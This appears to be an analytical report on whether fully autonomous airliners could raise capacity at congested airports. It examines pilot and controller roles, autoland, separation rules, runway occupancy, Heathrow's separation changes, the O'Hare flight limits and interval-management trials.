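# Fully autonomous aircraft at congested airports: runway capacity and the role of the human pilot

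## What do pilots, automation and controllers each do today?

A fully autonomous aircraft would fly from one airport to another and choose among courses of action on the way without human input. No airliner in service does this, although airliners fly automatically for most of their time in the air. In *The Journey Towards Autonomy in Civil Aerospace* (2020), the Aerospace Technology Institute, a British body that funds aviation research, expects airliners to go first to a single pilot and eventually to none. Interest in autonomy comes partly from crew costs and a possible shortage of pilots, and partly from congestion at airports.

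An airport is congested when, for part of the day, airlines want to land and take off more aircraft than its runways, taxiways, gates and surrounding airspace can handle. If a runway can take 40 landings an hour and airlines schedule 44 in each of three consecutive hours, 12 aircraft are still waiting at the end of the third hour, and the last of them lands about 18 minutes late. If fog cuts the rate to 30 an hour, 42 aircraft are waiting and the last one lands 84 minutes late. Small changes in runway throughput (the number of landings and take-offs a runway handles in an hour) therefore have large effects on delay. Where an airport caps its schedule, the shortage instead prevents airlines from offering some flights.

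### The crew, the autopilot and the controller

An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. The captain is in command and decides before each flight which of them will fly it (SKYbrary, *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*), so the first officer may well make the landing. The one who flies is called the "pilot flying", and the other is the "pilot monitoring". According to *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's path and systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot monitoring also works the radio and runs the checklists.

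The autopilot holds a heading, an altitude or a programmed route that the pilots have selected, while a companion system adjusts engine thrust. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is controlling the aircraft at all times, whether the automatic systems are on or off. Both pilots must know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there by hand.

Controllers manage the traffic. Their first priority, according to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, is to keep aircraft apart and warn crews of danger. They work mainly through clearances, which give an aircraft permission to do a specified thing, such as land or cross a runway. Controllers base clearances on the traffic and airport conditions they know about, and the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015) states that a clearance never authorises a pilot to fly unsafely.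 A crew that thinks a clearance is unsafe asks for another one. In an emergency, the pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight, may depart from the rules.

### One flight, from pushback to parking

When an Airbus A320 leaves one busy American hub for another, a tug pushes it back from the gate and a ground controller gives the crew a route to the departure runway. The pilots steer by hand. Under the FAA's *AIM* (2023), a manual for pilots, they read back the runway assignment, any clearance to enter a runway and any instruction to stop short of one. If they don't read back a stop instruction, the controller has to ask them to. None of this involves the autopilot, and ATI marked automatic pushback and taxiing as new features in its 2020 sketch of an autonomous flight.

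The tower controller decides when the aircraft may enter the runway and when it may take off. The pilot flying then takes off by hand, often with automatic thrust, though manufacturers have demonstrated automatic take-off. Once the aircraft is above a minimum height, the crew can engage the autopilot. From then on, whenever the controller assigns a heading or an altitude, the pilot monitoring acknowledges it, the pilot flying selects it, and the autopilot flies it. The crew must question any heading or altitude that looks wrong.

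*How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* (Barry, 2018) examined a year of data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On nearly 80 per cent of them, the pilots flew by hand for just four minutes, or under 6 per cent of the average flight. On 95 per cent, they did so for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds. Those minutes fall just after take-off and just before landing, when the aircraft is also using the runway that others are waiting for.

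During descent, the arrival controller puts aircraft in order and spaces them by assigning headings and speeds. The FAA requires crews to keep within 10 knots of an assigned speed. Two aircraft assigned 180 knots can therefore both comply while the one behind closes on the one in front at 20 knots, or a nautical mile every three minutes, and controllers have to allow for this when spacing them.

In good weather, the controller can give pilots part of the job of keeping aircraft separated. If the crew reports the preceding aircraft in sight and accepts a clearance to follow it visually, the pilots become responsible for keeping a safe interval behind it and avoiding its wake turbulence, the swirling air that can upset a following aircraft. The reported cloud ceiling must be at least 1,000 feet and the visibility at least three miles.

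Near the ground, the crew's one remaining decision is whether to land or go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away for another attempt. The pilots must go around if they cannot see enough of the runway or its lights at the prescribed height, or if they judge for any other reason that a landing would be unsafe. The controller can also order a go-around.

The aircraft must leave the runway after landing, and the controller may name an exit. *Runway Exiting*, a passage in the FAA's rules for controllers, advises against giving such instructions just before or immediately after touchdown. Other traffic waits to cross ahead of the landed aircraft until it has finished its landing roll. Under the FAA's *Airport Traffic Control*, the landed crew must also have acknowledged an instruction to turn off or stop before the crossing point, unless the controller can see the aircraft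 leaving the runway. The crew then taxis to the gate by hand, with the same readbacks as before.

### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Most large airports guide arrivals with an instrument landing system (ILS), which sends out two radio beams. The localizer marks the runway centreline and the glide slope marks the angle of descent. An autopilot can follow both beams until the last part of the approach, when the pilot disconnects it and lands the aircraft. Autoland lands the aircraft automatically, normally with the crew monitoring. Airbus aircraft can autoland using an ILS or a satellite-based equivalent, and Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) notes that the certification covers landings with one engine out.

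The technique is old. The first automatic landing of a commercial aircraft with passengers took place at Paris-Orly on 9 January 1969, according to Norden, in *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, an article of 2011 in Airbus's safety magazine. Its main use is in fog. Regulators sort low-visibility landings by two numbers, the decision height, at which the crew must see enough to continue or else go around, and the runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway. IVAO's *IFR precision approach and minima*, a guide for users of flight simulators, gives these values:

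- Category I: a decision height of 200 feet or more and a visual range of at least 550 metres.
- Category II: a decision height between 100 and 200 feet and a visual range of at least 300 metres.
- Category III: a decision height below 100 feet, or none at all, and a visual range that can fall below 200 metres.

The guide also splits Category III into three parts, a division that the current international classification has dropped. National figures differ a little. Norden writes that autoland is compulsory in Category III because the pilots would see the runway too late to land by hand.

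Yet autoland is rare, at least in the best available count. *A Study of Normal Operational Landing Performance* (van Es, van der Geest and colleagues, 2007) analysed 40,764 ILS landings by narrow-body jets at one European airline and found 511, about 1.3 per cent, in which the autopilot and automatic thrust stayed on until touchdown. These data are old and from a single airline, and they seem to conflict with the FAA's July 2021 safety alert, *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Notification and Pilot Awareness*, which describes autoland as common even in good weather and gives reasons such as crew fatigue, practice, and wear on tyres and brakes. Both can be true if some airlines use autoland far more than others. Barry writes that crews usually land by hand when the visibility allows.

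One reason pilots land by hand is that fog is unusual. In van Es and colleagues' sample, visibility was 10 kilometres or better in 74 to 92 per cent of landings, depending on the aircraft type. Autoland also has limits on wind, runway slope and airfield altitude, and an airline has to check each runway before its crews may use autoland there. Pilots also need to practise hand flying, and the FAA wants airlines to identify suitable occasions for it.

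Aircraft and vehicles near the ILS aerials can bend the beam that guides an automatic landing. American controllers keep taxiing aircraft and vehicles out of the critical area when the ceiling is below 800 feet or the visibility below two miles, but they need not do so in better weather. In the summer of 2018 a crew flew an autoland in such weather without telling the controllers. A departing aircraft probably disturbed the localizer, and the landing aircraft drifted left. The pilots noticed at 50 to 70 feet and began a go-around, but the aircraft touched down in the grass. *Case Study SIA 327*, on the pilot-run website Code7700, reports that the crew in a Boeing accident on 3 November 2011 had also not told controllers about their autoland, although the airline encouraged its pilots to use the system in such weather. Protecting the beam on every landing would mean holding other traffic back,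 which would be a problem if automation is meant to increase the amount of traffic an airport can handle.

When the beam is sound, autoland is very good. In data from van Es and colleagues, automatic landings touched down closer to the start of the runway than manual ones, and with less scatter. A consistent touchdown point determines only part of the time an aircraft spends on the runway, because the ground roll that follows depends on braking and on the exit the crew wants. Norden reports that one European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and judged five of the approaches unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. At an airport with 600 landings a day, all of them automatic, the same rate of one in 145 would produce about four unsuccessful approaches a day. Some would be trivial, like Norden's example of a system that lost part of its backup at 500 feet, but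 a person or an automated system would still have to deal with each one.

Norden describes three other cases in which crews took over. At New York's Kennedy airport, an aircraft approached too fast in a crosswind close to the autoland limit and veered after touchdown. It struck two runway lights before the crew steered it back to the centreline by hand. In Singapore, the localizer signal failed for about ten seconds and a red warning came on at roughly 200 feet. The pilots, who could already see the runway, disconnected the autopilot and landed. In Taipei, another signal disturbance made the aircraft wander as it rolled along the runway, and the crew steered it manually.

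### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic aircraft carries out a set task by fixed rules, while a person decides whether to continue. An autonomous aircraft would make that decision too. Even if an automatic aircraft landed perfectly every time, it could not judge whether it ought to land. If a thunderstorm were moving over the far end of the runway, or the crew ahead had reported poor braking, it would keep following the radio beam down unless a person stopped it.

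How well and how far an aircraft can fly itself has little to do with whether it is automatic or autonomous. Barry recounts that in 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic, from the start of its take-off in Newfoundland until after its landing in England, with no human input beyond the press of one switch, yet it was still automatic. ATI makes much the same distinction, although it also expects an autonomous system to learn and adapt its behaviour. A system does not need to do this to be autonomous. Software that never changed after certification would still be choosing without a person if it weighed fuel, weather and traffic and picked another airport.

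The Singapore case shows the difference between automation and autonomy. The system detected a bad signal and lit a warning, and the crew did the rest. An engineer could replace the crew's part with a rule that the aircraft climbs away whenever the warning lights, which would still be automation. But after a go-around, someone must decide what to request from the controller, and an aircraft would need autonomy to make that decision itself. The FAA lists the options as another approach, a hold until conditions improve, or a flight to an alternate airport. The right choice depends on the remaining fuel, the weather and perhaps whether a passenger is sick.

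"Pilotless" and "autonomous" mean different things. A pilotless aircraft has no pilot on board, but a remote pilot on the ground may make every decision for it. An aircraft with two pilots in their seats could, in principle, be autonomous.

### The two claims

Supporters of autonomy claim that it would raise capacity. ATI expects autonomous systems to enable "higher capacity and even safer air transport systems", though this is part of a vision for the industry, not a measured result. The claim can hold at a congested airport only if human imprecision or delay accounts for some of the gap between aircraft. Possible sources include the 10-knot speed tolerance, the scatter in touchdown points and the spoken readbacks. However, the autopilot already flies most of the approach, and a better one might deliver the same gains with both pilots still aboard.

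The opposing claim is that removing pilots would reduce safety or accountability. On safety, the FAA states that the duties of pilots and controllers overlap on purpose, so that one can often make up for a failure of the other. An aircraft without a pilot would need another way to make up for controllers' failures. Norden's three cases give the safety claim only limited support. They cover landings where autoland went wrong, with no matching set of landings that pilots flew badly by hand, and at Kennedy the crew had itself allowed a poorly stabilised approach to continue. On accountability, the pilot in command answers for the flight today. ATI, which favours autonomy, accepts that machine decisions would raise questions of culpability and liability, and that industry and regulators should work through them before an accident forces them to.

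## What limits the number of flights a runway can handle?

When one aircraft lands behind another, it must be far enough back for the leading aircraft's wake to weaken and for that aircraft to leave the runway. The two must also stay a minimum distance apart, which regulators base partly on the performance of the surveillance system, usually radar. The largest gap required by any of these rules is the minimum allowed. Controllers add a buffer because aircraft do not arrive exactly when planned, and if the runway also handles take-offs, they must leave room for departures.

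### Wake and radar separation

A small aircraft that flies into the wake of a large one can roll violently. Brooker (2002) writes in *Airport Safety, Capacity and Investment* that wake separation dates from the arrival of the jumbo jets, and that regulators set the distances cautiously. Under the British rules he reproduces, a medium-sized jet such as a Boeing 737 had to stay five nautical miles behind a heavy jet, and a heavy jet had to stay four nautical miles behind another.

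Broad categories waste space because they give every pair of aircraft the distance that the worst pair needs. Regulators have therefore divided the categories more finely. The European scheme, RECAT-EU, has six, based on weight and wingspan. *Analysis of the Relationship Between Runway Occupancy Time (ROT) and Aircraft Separation* (Pérez Maroto, Serrano-Mira and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum separations that apply at Barcelona, some of which are shown below in nautical miles. The Airbus A380 is a Super Heavy, the A320 is an Upper Medium, and a Light aircraft weighs 15 tonnes or less.

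| Aircraft in front | Super Heavy behind | Upper Heavy behind | Upper Medium behind | Light behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Heavy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Upper Heavy | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Upper Medium | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Light | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Each 2.5 in the table is Barcelona's radar minimum, and the other figures are wake minima. Most airports have a radar minimum of three miles or more. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization allows 2.5 miles only under certain conditions, including that landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average.

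The landing order matters too. If half of the arrivals were Upper Heavy and half Upper Medium, alternating the two types would make the minimum distance switch between 4 and 2.5 miles, for an average of 3.25. Landing them in pairs, two heavy and then two medium, would reduce the average to 3. Controllers try to put aircraft in an order that avoids the largest distances.

### The spacing buffer

If controllers aimed for exactly the minimum, about half of the gaps would come out too small. They aim for something longer, and how much longer depends on how unpredictable the arrivals are. A simple formula captures this:

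hourly arrivals = 3600 / (minimum gap in seconds + z × σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the arrival times, a measure of how widely they scatter around the planned times. The factor z sets how often a gap may fall below the minimum. A larger z means fewer short gaps but also fewer landings.

For example, if the minimum is 3 nautical miles and the following aircraft's ground speed is 140 knots, it covers that distance in 77.1 seconds. If σ is 10 seconds and one gap in 20 is allowed to fall below the minimum, z is 1.645 for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the buffer is 16.5 seconds. The planned gap is then 93.6 seconds, so the runway can handle 38.5 arrivals an hour, compared with 46.7 without the buffer.

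At this rate, one short gap in 20 is about two an hour. Few of these need to become actual breaches, because a controller who sees a gap closing can slow the following aircraft or order a go-around. But intervening takes time and attention. If only one gap in 100 could be short, z would rise to 2.326 and the rate would fall to 35.9 an hour. The choice of z therefore changes the rate by two or three landings an hour, even if flying accuracy stays the same.

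The formula simplifies by assuming a normal distribution and a single type of aircraft. A real stream of arrivals requires an average over all pairs of consecutive aircraft. For the alternating heavy and medium jets above, all at 140 knots, this gives 36 landings an hour. Grouping the jets in pairs of the same type brings the rate back to 38.5.

Brooker uses a similar buffer and thinks that fitting it to real data would give a multiplier of about 1.5 for σ. He adds that controllers do not calculate any of this, and that the term represents their experience and intuition. He attributes σ to both controllers, who set the initial spacing with their instructions, and pilots, who then alter it by slowing down earlier or later than expected on the final approach. The layout of the airspace also affects σ, since aircraft that make a 90-degree turn onto the final approach may be harder to space than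 those with a long, straight run in. σ is the only term in the formula that more precise flying would directly reduce, but the controllers' contribution to it would remain.

### Time on the runway

A controller cannot normally let an aircraft cross the start of the runway until the one ahead has left it, so runway occupancy time can also limit landings. To measure how often it does, Pérez Maroto and colleagues collected the positions that aircraft broadcast during 334,389 approaches to Barcelona in 2023 and 2024. From these they kept 112,080 pairs of successive landings on runway 24R, which typically runs short of capacity. A pair counted only if the second aircraft was within three miles of its minimum distance from the first when the first crossed the start of the runway, so that the runway was plausibly busy.

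For each pair of landing aircraft, they measured how long the first stayed inside a boundary drawn around the runway. They compared this with the actual time between the two landings and with the separation minimum, converted into seconds using the second aircraft's approach speed.

Runway occupancy was longer than the actual gap in only five pairs, but longer than the minimum gap in 660, or 0.59 per cent. If controllers had spaced every aircraft exactly at the minimum, about one arrival in 170 would have reached a runway that was still occupied.

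Upper Medium jets made up 96.6 per cent of the arrivals. They spent an average of 44.9 seconds on the runway. The minimum gap between two of them averaged 69.1 seconds, and the actual gap averaged 98.1 seconds. The 29-second difference corresponds to about one nautical mile. Not all of it is a buffer against imprecision, because the study included pairs spaced up to three miles beyond the minimum, and some of those gaps were probably long because no aircraft was ready to fill them.

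The count of five is probably too low. Pérez Maroto and colleagues excluded approaches that did not end in a landing, so a crew that went around because the runway was still occupied would not appear in the data. They also discarded occupancy times above 100 seconds as outliers. A few of those may have been measurement errors, but an aircraft that really does take more than 100 seconds to clear the runway is likely to delay the next one.

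Pérez Maroto and colleagues conclude that runway occupancy is much more likely to be the limit where the radar minimum applies than where wake sets the gap. This makes sense because wake gaps are longer. An Upper Medium jet must stay an average of 104 seconds behind an Upper Heavy one, about twice as long as the heavy jet spends on the runway. But the Barcelona data hardly test the conclusion. Wake set the minimum in only 172 of the 112,080 pairs, and occupancy exceeded the minimum in one of them, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. The researchers found the difference using curves they fitted to the data. For pairs of Upper Medium jets, those curves put the chance that occupancy exceeds the actual gap at about 18 times the observed frequency.

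The evidence is stronger that runway occupancy will become the limit if regulators reduce the separation minima further. European researchers have proposed a radar minimum of 2 miles. At the speeds in the Barcelona data, an aircraft covers that distance in about 55 seconds, only about ten seconds longer than the average landing aircraft occupies the runway. Kolos-Lakatos and Hansman (2017), in *A System Level Study of New Wake Turbulence Separation Concepts*, simulated nine proposed wake rules at seven busy American airports and also found that runway occupancy can replace approach spacing as the limit at 2 miles or less.

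Barcelona is a favourable case because its procedures require crews to leave the runway promptly and its occupancy times are short compared with those at other airports. Poorly placed exits or more heavy jets would bring runway occupancy closer to limiting the number of flights. Heavy jets spent 52 to 56 seconds on Barcelona's runway. Airports can shorten occupancy with angled exits that aircraft can take at higher speed, and crews can help by planning which exit to use.

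### Fitting take-offs between landings

Many runways handle landings and take-offs alternately. The departing aircraft lines up behind the one that has just landed, waits for it to leave the runway, and then takes off before the next arrival. Brooker adds up the time that this takes:

T = AO + DO + SB + k × σ

T is the average time between landings. AO is the runway occupancy time of the arriving aircraft, and DO is the time the departing aircraft needs from the start of its roll until it is airborne. SB is a safety buffer between that moment and the next landing, and Brooker suggests about 30 seconds for it. The last term is again an allowance for unpredictable arrivals, where k is about 1.5.

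If we again assume illustrative values, with 45 seconds for the landing, 40 for the take-off and 10 for σ, T is 130 seconds. The runway then handles 27.7 landings and as many take-offs an hour, or about 55 flights. That is more flights than in the landing-only example but fewer landings. Aircraft rolling along the ground take up most of the 130 seconds. The σ term, which reflects the controllers' uncertainty, takes up 15 seconds, compared with 16.5 of the 93.6 seconds on the landing-only runway.

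If controllers choose too small a k, they have to order too many go-arounds or hold back departures because the next arrival is too close. If they choose too large a k, the runway stands empty between flights. When they space the arrivals, they may not know which departure will use a particular gap. Heavy jets take longer to get airborne, so controllers leave room for one more often than they need to. Tailoring each gap to its departure could shorten the average gap, but Brooker points out that controllers would have to know the order of landings and take-offs 15 or 20 minutes ahead.

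### What Heathrow gained

London Heathrow has the best-documented recent gains in landing rate. NATS, the company that runs its air traffic control, tackled headwinds first. A headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so if they must stay a fixed distance apart, the time between landings grows. In the illustrative example, a 20-knot headwind would cut the speed over the ground from 140 knots to 120 and the rate from 38.5 landings an hour to 33.8. Heathrow's real figures were similar. NATS's *World first ‘Time Based Separation’ goes live at Heathrow* (2015) gives around 40 landings an hour on a normal day and as few as 32 when it was windy.

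NATS studied more than 150,000 flights and found that wakes also fade faster in strong headwinds, so aircraft can safely fly closer together if they keep the same time interval. Since 2015, its controllers have used a tool that calculates the spacing for each pair of aircraft from live wind data sent by the aircraft. NATS (2025) says the tool has cut headwind delays by more than 60 per cent.

In December 2024, NATS added pairwise separation, which sets the wake minimum for each combination of aircraft types. Dale Reeson, Heathrow's director of airside operations, gives an interview in NATS's *A real game changer*, where the number of possible combinations is about 10,000, in place of six broad categories. NATS compared the first five months of 2025 with the same months of 2024:

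| | January–May 2024 | January–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Landings an hour, 6am to 10am | 39.32 | 40.57 |
| Arrivals with no delay | 17.84% | 24.04% |
| Average delay per arrival | 5.55 minutes | 4.46 minutes |

The landing rate rose by 3.2 per cent, or about five extra landings over the four morning hours. Delay fell by almost 20 per cent, which is plausible at an airport so close to capacity. Brooker thinks the curve of delay against traffic is the only curve in queueing theory that really matters for airports, and he recommends scheduling slightly fewer flights than the runway can safely handle.

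It is less certain how much of the improvement came from pairwise separation. NATS compared two periods without using another airport as a control, and it acknowledges that many factors affect performance. It also sells the tool to other airports. Reeson credits the change with one additional arrival an hour at certain times of day, which agrees with the table. But he also credits airlines and ground handlers with much of Heathrow's better punctuality in 2025.

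NATS produced the gain, whatever its exact size, by changing how it calculated the gaps between aircraft and giving controllers a tool for achieving them. Both changes were on the ground, and each aircraft still had two pilots.

Other airports may gain less. Kolos-Lakatos and Hansman found that each additional wake category adds less capacity than the one before, and that five or six well-chosen categories capture most of the benefit of static pairwise rules. The gain also depends on the mix of aircraft. Lanza Rausell (2026), in *Next-Gen Runway Capacity Modelling*, simulated several Spanish airports. Where parallel runways handled landings and take-offs separately, pairwise rules gave a meaningful gain only when more than about 11 per cent of the aircraft were heavy. On a single runway with both landings and take-offs, they helped at every share of heavy aircraft he tested. In the Barcelona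 sample, heavy aircraft made up about 0.16 per cent of arrivals on runway 24R and wake almost never set the gap, so finer wake rules would do very little there.

In his model, the benefit of time-based separation also varied with runway layout, becoming meaningful in headwinds above about 4 knots on the parallel runways, 12 knots on the single runway and 25 knots on the converging runways. The main constraint on converging and intersecting runways was their geometry, since an aircraft on one runway can block the other.

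### Limits beyond the runway

A shortage of taxiways or controllers can limit an airport's flights before runway capacity does. Published schedules for Chicago O'Hare showed more than 3,080 flights on peak days in the summer of 2026, 14.9 per cent above the previous summer's peak. Even in that earlier summer, only 58 per cent of arrivals and 56 per cent of departures ran without delay. The FAA responded with an order, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (Federal Register, 2026), which limits the airport to 2,708 scheduled flights a day between 6am and midnight.

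The FAA initially reviewed the summer's schedules against runway capacity, but then concluded that construction on the airfield made ground movement the tighter limit. More precise landings would not have helped, because they would have delivered aircraft faster to taxiways that could not take them. Chicago's aviation department objected to a cap below the runways' demonstrated capacity and told the FAA that the construction would be less disruptive than in 2025. The FAA raised its proposed limit from 2,608 to 2,708.

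The FAA (2026) later moved the start of the limit from 17 May to 2 June, and a U.S. Department of Transportation notice extends it to 30 October 2027. Illinois senators Durbin and Duckworth (2026) wrote to express concern about the extension. They say the FAA gave construction as the main reason for it.

The order also divides the day into half-hours, with limits between 30 and 84 flights. If every half-hour could run at 84 flights, the airport would handle 3,024 a day, close to what the airlines wanted. Some of the quieter periods reflect low demand. The FAA requires others because of staffing and because controllers need time to change runway configurations safely. These required periods also give the airport time to recover from delays.

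Controllers are slow to replace. Afar's *A Major U.S. Airport Is Being Forced to Cut Hundreds of Flights* (2026) notes that trainees spend several years learning on the job before they work traffic independently. The FAA reports more than 11,000 certified controllers, the most in over six years, and more than 4,000 trainees. O'Hare has three control towers, which complicates staffing and the introduction of automation tools that developers usually design for a single tower. In 2025, the FAA limited flights at Newark after serious staffing problems coincided with telecommunications failures and construction.

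Controllers' workload limits how many aircraft even a fully staffed tower can handle, because each additional aircraft means more instructions, more readbacks and another gap to watch. Workload also restricts which separation rules an airport can use. Pérez Maroto and colleagues write that controllers could not manage the more complex schemes without computer support, and nobody could memorise Heathrow's 10,000 combinations.

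Gates also limit an airport, because an aircraft that lands but has nowhere to park occupies a taxiway or apron that others need. At O'Hare, gates helped create the demand as well. CBS News' *FAA orders Chicago O'Hare International Airport to cut over 300 planned flights* (2026) explains that the airport gives more gates to airlines with more flights, and that American and United were competing for them. Both therefore had an incentive to schedule more flights than the airfield could handle on time, and increasing runway capacity would not remove that incentive.

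Bad weather can lower several limits at once. In cloud or fog, crews cannot follow another aircraft by sight, and controllers have to keep the landing system's radio beam free from interference. Brooker notes that a landing system with smaller protected zones would allow more traffic in poor visibility. Thunderstorms can close approach routes, and a change of wind can force an airport to use a set of runways that handles fewer flights.

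Planning restrictions and fines can keep flights below the number an airport could physically handle. Governments impose them because people who live nearby object to noise and pollution. Brooker reports that airlines were often willing to pay noise penalties of around €1,500 a flight, at a time when an additional flight at a crowded British airport was worth €3,000 or more to them. But airlines cannot pay to exceed a cap on total flights. Heathrow has such a cap, so the additional morning landings shortened the queue in the air without adding flights to the schedule.

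## How much capacity could automatic flying add?

More precise flying shortens the spacing buffer but not the separation minimum, which regulators set. In the earlier example, with a minimum of 3 nautical miles and an approach speed of 140 knots, the runway handled 38.5 arrivals an hour when σ, the scatter in arrival times, was 10 seconds. Halving σ to 5 seconds cuts the buffer from 16.5 seconds to 8.2 and raises the rate to 42.2 an hour. Perfect timing would remove the buffer and raise the rate to 46.7, so precision could add at most 8.2 landings an hour to the original 38.5, or 21 per cent.

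To gain more, regulators would have to cut the minimum. An aircraft at 140 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in 64.3 seconds, so with σ at 5 seconds the rate would be 49.6 an hour, provided that the runway was always clear in time. Suppose that landing aircraft occupy it for 55 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The next aircraft's arrival time varies too, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An aircraft that finds the runway occupied has to go around, so it makes sense to tolerate only one such case in 100 (z = 2.33):

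gap needed = 55 + 2.33 × √(8² + 5²) ≈ 77 seconds

This allows 46.8 arrivals an hour. Runway occupancy is now the limit, and it removes almost 3 of the 7.5 landings an hour that the smaller minimum would otherwise have added. Even perfect arrival timing would raise the rate only to 48.9, because occupancy times would still vary.

An airport with an average runway occupancy of 55 seconds would not qualify for the 2.5-mile minimum, because the international rule requires an average of 50 seconds or less. At 50 seconds, occupancy requires a gap of 72 seconds, almost exactly the gap that separation and its buffer require. With these assumed spreads, airports qualify at about the point where occupancy stops being the tighter limit.

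### Interval management

The most direct way to reduce σ is interval management, in which an aircraft adjusts its speed to keep an assigned gap behind the one ahead. The controller specifies the gap and which aircraft to follow. Equipment on board receives the leading aircraft's broadcast position, then calculates and displays a suitable speed, which the pilots enter into the autopilot. When the gap drifts, the equipment displays a new speed, and it can do this more often than a controller who is talking to a dozen aircraft.

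The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2025) describes a trial on passenger flights for which American Airlines fitted the equipment to its whole fleet of Airbus A321s. Controllers at the Albuquerque centre, who handle Phoenix arrivals before the airport's approach controllers do, issued more than 1,475 interval management clearances between November 2022 and November 2024. The FAA measured how far the actual gaps were from the assigned ones at a chosen point on the route, and compared these errors with those of aircraft that controllers were trying to deliver at scheduled times.

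| | Standard deviation of error | Within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval management, all 552 time-based operations | 10 seconds | 88% |
| Interval management, 298 operations after filtering | 5 seconds | 93% |
| Controllers with computer-generated speed advice | 27 seconds | 34% |
| Controllers without speed advice | 31 seconds | 31% |

The filter left out the first year, crews who largely ignored the displayed speeds, and aircraft that had too little distance left to correct a large initial error. This is a reasonable way to find out what the equipment can do, but a busy airport has to space all its arrivals. In the runway example, the filtered figure would give 42.2 landings an hour and the unfiltered figure 38.5.

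The comparison with controllers exaggerates the improvement. Their screens showed delays in whole minutes, and they did not normally try to correct errors of less than 31 seconds. They were also aiming for a scheduled time, whereas interval management aims for a gap behind another aircraft. A fairer comparison uses the gaps between successive aircraft at one point on the Phoenix arrival route, which had a standard deviation of 16 seconds with interval management and 20 seconds without it. This comparison is also imperfect, because controllers assigned several different gaps during the trial, which raised the 16-second figure, and nobody recorded the gaps they intended for the other aircraft.

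In the trial, the FAA also stopped measuring errors 50 nautical miles from Phoenix, before the aircraft had slowed down for landing and joined the final approach.

NASA had tested that later part of the flight in 2017. *Flight Test Evaluation of the ATD-1 Interval Management Application*, by Swieringa, Wilson and colleagues, describes 19 days of flights in Washington state with three aircraft, two of them carrying prototype spacing equipment. The main runs ended at the final approach fix, where the last straight descent to the runway begins. In 77 runs, the following aircraft spent the last part of the arrival on the same route as its leader. The equipment could measure the gap and correct it, and every run ended within 10 seconds of the goal, with standard deviations below 3 seconds.

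In another 41 runs, aircraft did not have to reach the target gap until the final approach fix. The equipment had to predict when each aircraft would get there, and 17 of the runs, or 41 per cent, missed the target by more than 10 seconds. Swieringa and colleagues had not established why, but they list four possible causes: wind forecasts, the design of the arrival routes, the deceleration rates that the software assumed, and pilots' departures from the speed guidance. An airport where streams of traffic join close to the runway would face this harder version of the problem.

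Several of the pilots were test pilots, who used the throttle and speed brakes more than airline crews normally would. The assigned gaps were generally between 150 and 210 seconds, roughly twice those on a busy runway. The test shows that an aircraft can hold a gap precisely, but it did not reproduce a full stream of arrivals. MITRE, an American research organisation, ran a simulation with controllers and crews and concluded that interval management is compatible with scheduling arrivals all the way to the runway. It wanted further work on tools to help both groups trust interval management.

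### Following the aircraft ahead on a screen

American's A321s could also display the aircraft ahead without speed commands. Crews select that aircraft on the screen, see how close it is and whether they are catching up, and judge the spacing. In good weather, crews may use the display if they lose sight of an aircraft they have agreed to follow visually.

The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2024) reports on the first year of a trial at Dallas-Fort Worth. It compares the landing gaps of American Airlines A321s at six airports in 2022 and 2023, depending on whether the crew had selected another aircraft within 25 nautical miles of the airport. The figures exclude gaps above 220 seconds, landings behind heavy jets and landings in poor weather.

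| Airport | Average gap, no aircraft selected | Average gap, aircraft selected |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 110 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 112 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Los Angeles | 134 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Miami | 129 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Philadelphia | 116 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Phoenix | 120 seconds | 105 seconds |

After allowing for demand, heavy jets and the airline, the FAA estimates that the gap between arrivals fell by 11 to 13 seconds. If Dallas could sustain its 13-second reduction for a whole hour, each arrival runway would handle four or five more aircraft. The shortest gaps did not change, so the improvement came from trimming the longer ones. Pilots reported that the display helped them avoid slowing down too early.

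The display may not have caused all of the difference. Crews have more reason to select it when another aircraft is close ahead, so short gaps may partly explain why crews used it. The FAA found that the difference persisted at every level of demand, but it measured demand by counting all the airport's arrivals in the previous 15 minutes, which doesn't show how close each crew was to the aircraft ahead. Assigning crews at random to use the display would separate the two explanations.

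The Dallas trial also let controllers tell a crew to follow an aircraft that the crew had identified only on the screen. Once the crew accepted, the controller no longer had to apply the normal separation minimum between the two aircraft. In a companion report with the same main title, the FAA (2025) finds that this was most useful when the weather was too poor for normal visual following but the cloud ceiling was above 1,000 feet and visibility was above three miles. In these conditions, each such operation shortened flights by an average of 17 seconds, but the landing gaps were about the same as when crews selected an aircraft themselves.

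### Braking, turning and taking off sooner

Automatic braking can ease the runway occupancy limit. The crew chooses an exit before landing, and the system adjusts the brakes so that the aircraft reaches it at a suitable speed. Airbus already offers such a system, called Brake to Vacate. It may add capacity mainly by making occupancy times more consistent. In the example, halving their spread from 8 seconds to 4 would reduce the gap the runway needs from 77 seconds to 70, even if the average stayed at 55. Separation would again be the limit, and the rate would rise from 46.8 to 49.6 landings an hour. Where separation is already the limit, as it usually was at Barcelona, better braking would add almost nothing.

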